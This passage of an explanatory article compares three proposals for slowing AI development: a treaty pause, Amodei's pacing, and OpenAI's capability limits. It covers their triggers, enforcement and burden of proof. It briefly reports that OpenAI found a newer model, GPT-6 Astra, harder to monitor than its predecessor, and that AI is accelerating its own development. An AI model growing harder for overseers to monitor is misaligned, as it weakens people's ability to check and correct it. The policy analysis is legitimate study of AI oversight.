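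Research is much harder to inspect than chips. Scher and colleagues would rely on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence, and think this is manageable because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. But they warn that once AI can do much of the research itself, governments would have to control how people run existing models as well as how they train new ones. Amodei says AI has been speeding up its own development since the summer, so a treaty drafted in 2025 may already be too loose.

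Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse the power to monitor chips and researchers, but argue that without a treaty, control of superintelligence could fall to between one and ten people. This argument will persuade readers who expect superintelligence soon, but others will see the treaty as new surveillance in return for protection they do not need.

Even perfect monitoring would not stop a country that openly broke the treaty. The other members would start with diplomacy and sanctions, and could then take stronger steps to disrupt that country's AI project. Because the treaty lets countries keep their chips, the other members might have little time to act. Destroying the chips could give them a decade or more, but would also take away AI services that people already use.

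### Pause, pacing and capability limits compared

The three main proposals for slowing AI differ most in what would allow development to continue.

| | Pause (Scher and colleagues) | Pacing (Amodei) | Capability limits (OpenAI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers it | The treaty taking effect | A significantly more capable model, or a capability threshold | A model reaching an agreed level of capability |
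| How long it lasts | Possibly decades | 60 to 90 days for each such model, longer if safety lags at a threshold | Until developers show adequate safeguards |
| Who enforces it | Governments, through inspections and sanctions | Government or licensed testers | Nobody named |
| What allows work to continue | Years of success in alignment research, wide agreement that the methods work, and controls on misuse | The end of the wait and, above a threshold, safety that has kept up | Proof of adequate safeguards for the next level |

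Amodei's waiting period ends on a fixed date, whatever researchers have learned by then, so it offers the least protection if safety research goes badly but carries the least risk of becoming permanent. Under his capability thresholds, by contrast, a developer that could not make its safety measures adequate for its model's abilities would have to stop until it could.

The proposals also differ in who bears the burden of proof. The treaty would require developers and scientists to show that further progress was safe before anyone resumed, while Amodei's waiting period would let research continue unless someone found a reason to stop it. If checking methods are as weak as supporters of a pause believe, neither side could prove its case, so the burden of proof would often decide the outcome.

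OpenAI's proposal could be very mild or very strict. A first limit far above today's models would change nothing for years. But Altman and Brockman want the limit to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, and OpenAI found in its own tests that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor. If that trend continues and developers set the limit honestly, they could reach it soon. They would then have to stop until they found a better way to monitor their models, which is what supporters of a pause are asking for.
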